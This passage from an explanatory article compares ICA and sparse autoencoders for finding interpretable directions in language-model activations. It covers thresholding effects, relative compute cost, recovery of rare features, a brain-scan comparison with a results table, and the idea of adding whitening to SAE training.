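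Part of this difference may come from the SAE's threshold. Suppose a direction has the values 2, 6, 3, 5 and 2 on five consecutive tokens. Subtracting a threshold of 4 and replacing negative results with zero leaves 0, 2, 0, 1 and 0, so one continuous span becomes two isolated peaks. Applying a similar threshold to the ICA scores, or plotting the SAE values before the threshold, would show how much of the difference remains.

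The evidence for this contrast also comes from one sentence, which Liu and Han plotted for Gemma and Qwen too. Most ICA components in their random audit responded to particular words or short phrases, so responding to long spans is not typical of ICA components.

### Cost and capacity

ICA's clearest advantage over SAEs is that it takes fewer computing resources. *Gemma Scope* contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the full set required about 20 pebibytes of saved activations and more than 20 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3. These totals cover several models, layers and parts of layers, so they can't be fairly compared with a single ICA fit.

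A fairer comparison uses one layer of Gemma 2 2B. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features was trained on 4 billion tokens, 4,000 times the million activations in Liu and Han's ICA fit. A FastICA round with $n$ activations and $d$ components takes about $4nd^2$ arithmetic operations, so 50 rounds take about $10^{15}$. Training the SAE takes roughly six operations per weight per token, or $1.8 \times 10^{18}$. By this estimate, the SAE needs about 1,700 times as much computation, not counting the computation needed to run Gemma and produce the activations.

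SAEs can also take much less compute to train than this. Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one GPU. When a public SAE exists, researchers can use it without training anything. ICA saves the most compute on new models, or on layers and kinds of text that no public SAE covers.

ICA finds far fewer directions than the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have about a million features. Its small sample also makes rare concepts harder to find. A concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens has about ten rows in a million activations, too few to influence the fit much, but appears about 40,000 times in 4 billion tokens. To find many rare concepts, ICA would therefore need more data as well as a way past the limit of $d$ components. The later fit in *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* already uses about 5.5 million tokens.

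An SAE with a large dictionary can still miss rare features. In a synthetic test, Korznikov and colleagues put 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 dictionary entries. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered 7 to 9 percent of the 3,200, almost all among the most frequent, and the best design recovered 43 percent. ICA could have returned at most 100 directions, enough for 3 percent of the features.

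### ICA and SAEs on brain scans

Other recent studies have used both ICA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *ConSim* (2025) includes them among its methods for extracting concepts from a model's activations, and *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) uses ICA as a baseline for SAE concepts. *BrainExplore*, by Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025), compares the two methods on brain scans of eight people looking at photographs.

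Each method split the scans into patterns of brain activity. Wasserman and colleagues checked the photographs that most strongly activated each pattern against a list of about 1,300 visual concepts, such as open mouths or bent knees. The table gives the average number of concepts that matched at least one pattern with an alignment score above 0.5. The last column includes the roughly 10,000 real scans per person plus about 120,000 scans that a model predicted from further photographs.

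| Method | Real scans only | With predicted scans |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 20 | 78 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| SAE | 104 | 219 |
| SAE and ICA together | 105 | 250 |

With only the real scans, ICA found fewer concepts than PCA. With the larger dataset, it found nearly as many as the SAEs, including about 31 that they missed. The gap was wider at a stricter threshold of 0.8, where the SAEs found 51 concepts and ICA found 34. A concept counts as found if a single pattern matches it, so the count favors methods that produce many patterns, and SAE dictionaries can be much larger than an ICA basis.

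These results suggest combining the methods, which ICA Lens also proposes for language models. SAEs could easily borrow ICA's whitening step. According to *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), researchers have largely overlooked whitening when training modern SAEs, although it makes the training problem easier. Some of the differences between ICA and public SAEs could therefore come from whitening rather than from ICA's search for non-Gaussian axes. Repeating Liu and Han's tests with SAEs trained on whitened activations would help separate these two effects.
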